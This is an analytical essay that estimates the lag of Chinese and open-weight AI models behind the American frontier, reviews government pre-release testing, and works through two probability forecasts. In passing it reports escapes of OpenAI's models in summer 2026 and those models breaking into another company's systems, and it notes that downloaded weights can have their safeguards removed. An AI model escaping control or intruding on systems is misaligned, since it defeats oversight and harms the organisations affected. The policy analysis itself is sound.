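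More efficient training explains more. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. xAI's Grok 4, released four months earlier, took an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, about 120 times as many, but scored only 2.4 points higher. That is about two months of progress, since another Epoch AI data set shows the frontier rising by 14 points a year since late 2024. xAI may have used its chips badly. Epoch AI also labels the Grok figure speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Grok 4 still took about 12 times as many operations.

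American companies have another explanation, distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that three American security agencies acted against distillation in autumn 2026 and that OpenAI published a report on its countermeasures. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model, released in July, to original work on the model's architecture. 佘 argues that Chinese models don't depend on distillation, because the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, improved after American companies had tightened their defences.

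If distillation had been essential and the new defences had worked, the gap should have widened. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that it narrowed, from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. That is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that distillation was essential. But Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences went up, and the defences may not block all distillation. A company can also distil another model while improving its own architecture.

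Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects distinguishes between two Chinese successes. DeepSeek-R1 came from a company that switched to reasoning models faster than many American ones did, while Kimi K3 came from scaling up methods that were already well known. Followers have an advantage in scaling up known methods because they can see which ones worked and skip the failed experiments. That advantage probably explains much of the difference between the 20-month gap implied by compute and the seven-month gap Epoch AI measured, though nobody has separated its effect from that of distillation. Because a developer in front has nobody to follow, a small gap is also weaker evidence of a coming Chinese lead than it looks.

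### Seven months, four months or 64 days

Later estimates of the gap mostly compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with America, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American.

The American testing centre, then called CAISI, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in general ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. The table converts these findings into months using the release dates of those models.

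| Comparison | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023–25 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, general ability | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, general ability | June 2026 | About 6 months (calculated) | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, cyber ability | June 2026 | About 4 months (calculated) | CAISI |
| Open and closed models, cyber ability | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
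| Open and closed models, cyber ability | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

The last two rows describe the same model. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, and counts the days since a public closed model first reached that score. Claude Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's score on about 1 September. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its online service since 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights. China's lag, as opposed to the lag of open models, was therefore 52 days when the model first became available.

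The choice of reference model matters too. Labs release models at irregular intervals, so a lagging model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can use the frontier model scoring just above the lagging model, the one scoring just below it, or smooth trend lines fitted to both groups.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, shows the difference. The nearest frontier model above it, Gemini 3 Pro, was five months old, and the nearest below, GPT-5 Pro, was 6.4 months old. A rough version of the trend method divides the 6.1 points between K2.6 and the best model at the time by 14 points a year, which gives 5.3 months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the trend estimate rose to 6.6 months while the other two hardly changed.

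The score is also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equal to about nine months of frontier progress. Some of that error probably affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison, but noise alone could still explain a difference of a month or two between estimates.

Whether a test is public or private makes a larger difference. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that uses 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which it defines as tests whose data outsiders can't see. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so private tests deserve more weight. A September finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also suggests a lag longer than the public tests show, at about seven months on a furniture-assembly test.

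The evidence supports a gap of about two to seven months for late 2026, depending on the task. The gap is near the top of that range on cyber tests and unusual tasks, and near the bottom on general indices. A forecast that the gap would stay at Epoch AI's seven-month average would have been somewhat too high for general ability and about right for cyber.

National inputs also fail to predict who leads in open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, almost twice the lag of Moonshot's Kimi. American companies have far more chips than Moonshot, but their strongest models are closed.

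### Testing before release as an outcome

For oversight, a comparable outcome is whether a state body tests a frontier model before its developer releases it. Such testing is only one step in oversight, but researchers can usually establish when it happened.

Among the six countries, Britain and the United States have a public record of such tests. Both tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release in late 2024, and Britain's institute has since examined pre-release versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Mythos 5.2. Their testing bodies also had the two largest known budgets of the six in 2024. But a random ranking would put these two countries on top one time in 15, and the American budget was barely larger than Canada's. Both bodies opened in November 2023, well before most of the others, and this head start explains their testing records at least as well as their budgets do.

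China is hard to classify because its rules require a security assessment before a chatbot reaches the public, but officials may or may not test the model themselves as part of it. If China were counted as a "yes", the answers would no longer closely match budgets.

Tests done after a model's release, such as CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, should be counted separately. Another such test, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) by Britain's AISI, found that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks and that neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June. The Kimi weights were released in November and can no longer be recalled.

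The open-weight lag is therefore also an indicator of oversight. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, the lag is roughly how long a government has before anyone can download a model with the same ability and remove its safeguards. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser, which users hadn't yet received, to create working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. With a lag of four to seven months, developers would have time to repair some software, but a government would struggle to pass a law.

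### What would have foretold America's changes

American oversight changed several times in 2025–26, so it offers a test of which indicators move first.

| Date | Change | Possible early sign |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 executive order on AI | The Republican platform of July 2024 promises repeal |
| June 2025 | The testing centre gets a new name and a narrower remit | The new government's public hostility to AI regulation |
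| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to testing | Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 show much stronger hacking abilities that spring |
| August 2026 | Congress asks why the centre has stopped publishing its reports | A new director leaves within days in April |
| October 2026 | The White House plans to bring in three of the centre's leaders | Coordination problems with the Commerce Department |

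None of the usual national measures would have helped a forecaster predict the revoked order, the narrower remit or the end of publication. The centre's appropriation stayed at about $10 million, the United States kept first place in Stanford's ranking, and US compute and private investment rose.

The more useful signs were who held office and how easily they could undo each arrangement. Trump could revoke the executive order with one signature and had promised to do so. In December 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of revocation at 90% or more. The centre was safer because companies wanted to work with it, but its remit was not written into law, so the administration could change it without a vote in Congress.

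The May 2026 agreements look like a response to the spring results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI describes as some of the largest jumps it had seen on long hacking tasks. The agreements followed within weeks, but negotiations may have begun before those results.

Hindsight makes all of these signs look clearer than they were. Someone who treated every alarming event as a sign would also have expected the escapes of OpenAI's models in summer 2026 to produce a federal law that year, but none had passed by December. A fair test would also list the warnings that led to nothing.

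### Forecast 1: a Chinese model in first place

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake the American frontier on "a major leaderboard", and gives two leaderboards as examples. These can disagree, so a forecast question needs to be more specific. Will a developer based in China hold sole first place on Artificial Analysis's main Intelligence Index at any time from 1 January to 30 June 2027?

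The base rate comes from the period since the start of 2023. Epoch AI's index has no Chinese leader up to the end of 2025, and the best Chinese models of 2026 came close on Artificial Analysis's index without leading it. That makes 16 quarters without a success. Laplace's rule, a standard correction for events that haven't happened yet, adds one success and one failure to the record. The chance of at least one success in the next two quarters is then

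$$1 - \frac{17}{18} \times \frac{18}{19} = \frac{2}{19} \approx 10.5\%$$

By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were 130, 95 and 64 days behind when their weights came out, an average of 96. If the next major Chinese release comes from the same distribution, the chance that it will be ahead is roughly 6%, allowing for the tiny sample. With two such releases in the period, the chance that at least one will be ahead is about 12%. This rough check treats the lags as random, though they might be shrinking over time, and it ignores the advantage of following.

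A forecaster can now adjust the odds for newer evidence. A probability of 10.5% equals odds of 0.118 to 1. Each factor below is a judgement about how much more likely the evidence would be if a Chinese lead were coming than if it were not.

| Evidence | Factor |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the open models' deficit on this index from 12 points to 3 | 2 |
| America's share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 | 0.8 |
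| A newer American model has pulled ahead since, and overtaking is harder than following | 0.8 |
| Private investment, researcher counts and public budgets | 1 |

The 12 and the 3 come from 佘. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the scores behind the 3, which are 55 for Kimi and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. The compute factor is close to 1 because the base rate already includes China's chip shortage, so the factor only accounts for the change in that shortage. Investment gets no adjustment because it predicted the last comparison so poorly.

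Multiplying gives odds of 0.118 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.151, or a probability of about 13%. The factor of 2 matters most. Changing it to 1.5 gives 10%, and changing it to 3 gives 18%. The same question about a leaderboard based on people's votes would call for higher starting odds, since by Lynch's account the lead there may already have changed hands.

Someone who relied on the 23:1 investment ratio might put the chance that a Chinese model leads at 1%. If none does, that forecast scores 0.0001 and the 13% forecast scores 0.017, so the 1% forecast does slightly better (lower is better). If one does lead, the scores are 0.98 and 0.76. One result won't show which method is better.

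### Forecast 2: a federal duty to submit models for testing

Voluntary tests make poor forecasting questions in the United States because the centre can test a model without telling anyone. A legal duty to test would be public, so a better question is whether a federal statute, regulation or executive order in force on 31 December 2027 will require developers to submit frontier models to government testing before release.

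No such rule has ever existed. The 2023 executive order came closest, but it required companies to report the results of their own tests. The base rate depends on when the count starts. If it starts in 2017, when Stanford's count of AI witnesses in Congress begins, there have been ten years without a rule, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/12, or 8%, chance of one in the next year. If it starts in 2023, when governments first set up bodies to test frontier models, there have been four, and the chance is 1/6, or 17%. The midpoint is 12.5%, or odds of 0.143 to 1.

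Pressure for a rule grew in 2026. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, two senators proposed an AI Safety Board with power to fine, and a House committee approved a bill to establish the testing centre in law. Together these events justify a factor of about 1.5, but no more, because committees approve many bills that never pass and the House bill would fund the centre without requiring companies to use it.

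The White House's preference for a voluntary pact lowers the estimate. The president would have to sign a statute or issue an order, and in September Trump asked companies to police themselves. A factor of 0.5 seems fair, though it would be lower if Trump hadn't also presided over the new testing agreements in May.

The deadline also matters. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began a year before the AI Office could enforce them, and an American statute signed in late 2027 might not take effect until 2028. An executive order could apply immediately, so a factor of 0.7 is enough to account for possible delays.

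The result is 0.143 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.075, or about 7%. Starting from the lower base rate would give 5%, and from the higher one 10%. A draft executive order that included a testing duty should raise the estimate several-fold. If Congress gave the centre the full $84 million that IFP recommends, its tests would probably improve a great deal, but the estimate should hardly change.
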